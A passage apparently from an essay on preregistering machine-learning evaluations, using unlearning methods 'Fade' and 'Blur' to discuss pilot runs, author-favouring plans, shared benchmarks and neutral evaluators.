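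A cut-off date also helps reviewers judge which comparisons they can fairly expect. They can request a comparison with a newer method, but its absence does not mean that the team was hiding something. The paper should still limit its claim to methods published before that date. If the newer method is clearly better than Fade, that matters more than the registered result to a reader choosing a method today.

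### Pilot runs before registration

Socart notes that researchers can look at their results first and register only the hypotheses that worked. Forbidding all experiments before registration would prevent this, but it can produce a useless plan. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know whether a language model could judge from part of a solution whether the answer would be correct. They first required the judge to give consistent rankings, and registered the thresholds for consistency in advance.

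Zhu and Zhang's project ended before they could study their original question because the judge failed two tests. When it ranked the same solutions twice in a short period, the rank correlation was 0.40, and the plan required 0.90. When they sent identical requests the next day, agreement was 0.78 instead of the required 0.99. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the requests would have shown that neither threshold was reachable.

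They kept to their thresholds, which makes the negative result convincing, but most teams would prefer to learn this from a small pilot. Pilots also help a team choose the number of seeds. With the standard deviation assumed for Fade, a comparison with five seeds would detect a true lead of 7 points about 80% of the time, but a lead of 5 points less than 30% of the time. A team that expects a 5-point lead would need more seeds.

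Pilots are safe enough if the team discloses them and doesn't reuse their data in the final test. Socart objects that a dataset can then support only one registered study, and that most NLP papers don't introduce new data. Zeny thinks more new test sets would be good. New data are fairly easy to produce for unlearning with invented authors but harder to find for real people or hazardous knowledge, so in those cases the team would have to set some aside at the start.

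### Plans written to favour the author

A team can follow its preregistered plan exactly and still run an unfair comparison. If its pilots show that Fade does well on small models, resists relearning better than it resists other attacks, and usually keeps 93% of utility, the team can register a small model, a relearning attack and a minimum utility of 90%. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers can preregister a poor measure or unrepresentative data, and that readers should not treat registration as proof of quality.

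Researchers can also register several plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that another registry, the Open Science Framework, makes plans public after a delay. These measures would not stop a determined cheat. Hullman calls preregistration "an honor system", and it is better suited to helping honest researchers avoid fooling themselves.

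Some of the bias is easier to prevent when other people read the plan before the experiments start. The inventors of Blur could check its tuning range and would have good reason to point out an unfair measure. A registered report would also let reviewers object while changes are still easy to make. Socart replies that this takes reviewers' time and that a public plan lets others copy the idea, or lets a team claim an idea it never tests. Sharing the plan privately with one or two baseline inventors would reduce the risk of copying, but only if the team trusts them.

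### Problems for a shared benchmark or a neutral evaluator

A shared benchmark is a better way to reduce the work of tuning. If every team registers its own comparison, each has to tune gradient difference again. A benchmark's organisers can tune it once, publish the settings and keep the test data secret, as the SemEval organisers did. They can also fix the measures and the utility rule before any team enters, so no team can choose them to suit its own method.

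But researchers who share a benchmark may gradually adapt their methods to it, and its measures may not fit a new kind of claim. A team that wants to show that Fade resists a new attack would still need its own plan. Benchmark organisers should also publish their rules in advance, including how many private attempts each team gets, to avoid a repeat of what happened on Chatbot Arena.

A neutral evaluator better addresses unequal effort and plans that favour the author, because it has no reason to prefer Fade to Blur. Independent results are rare in AI as a whole. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the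 cases. Differences in set-up can cause such gaps, so they are not evidence of cheating, but a reader with only one report cannot know whether another team would have got the same number.

A neutral team needs funding, and it may tune an unfamiliar method badly. It should therefore let the inventors of each method suggest a range of settings, then run all the searches itself with equal budgets. It would also need to preregister its exclusion rules, because a team with no favourite method might still exclude results to make its table tidier.
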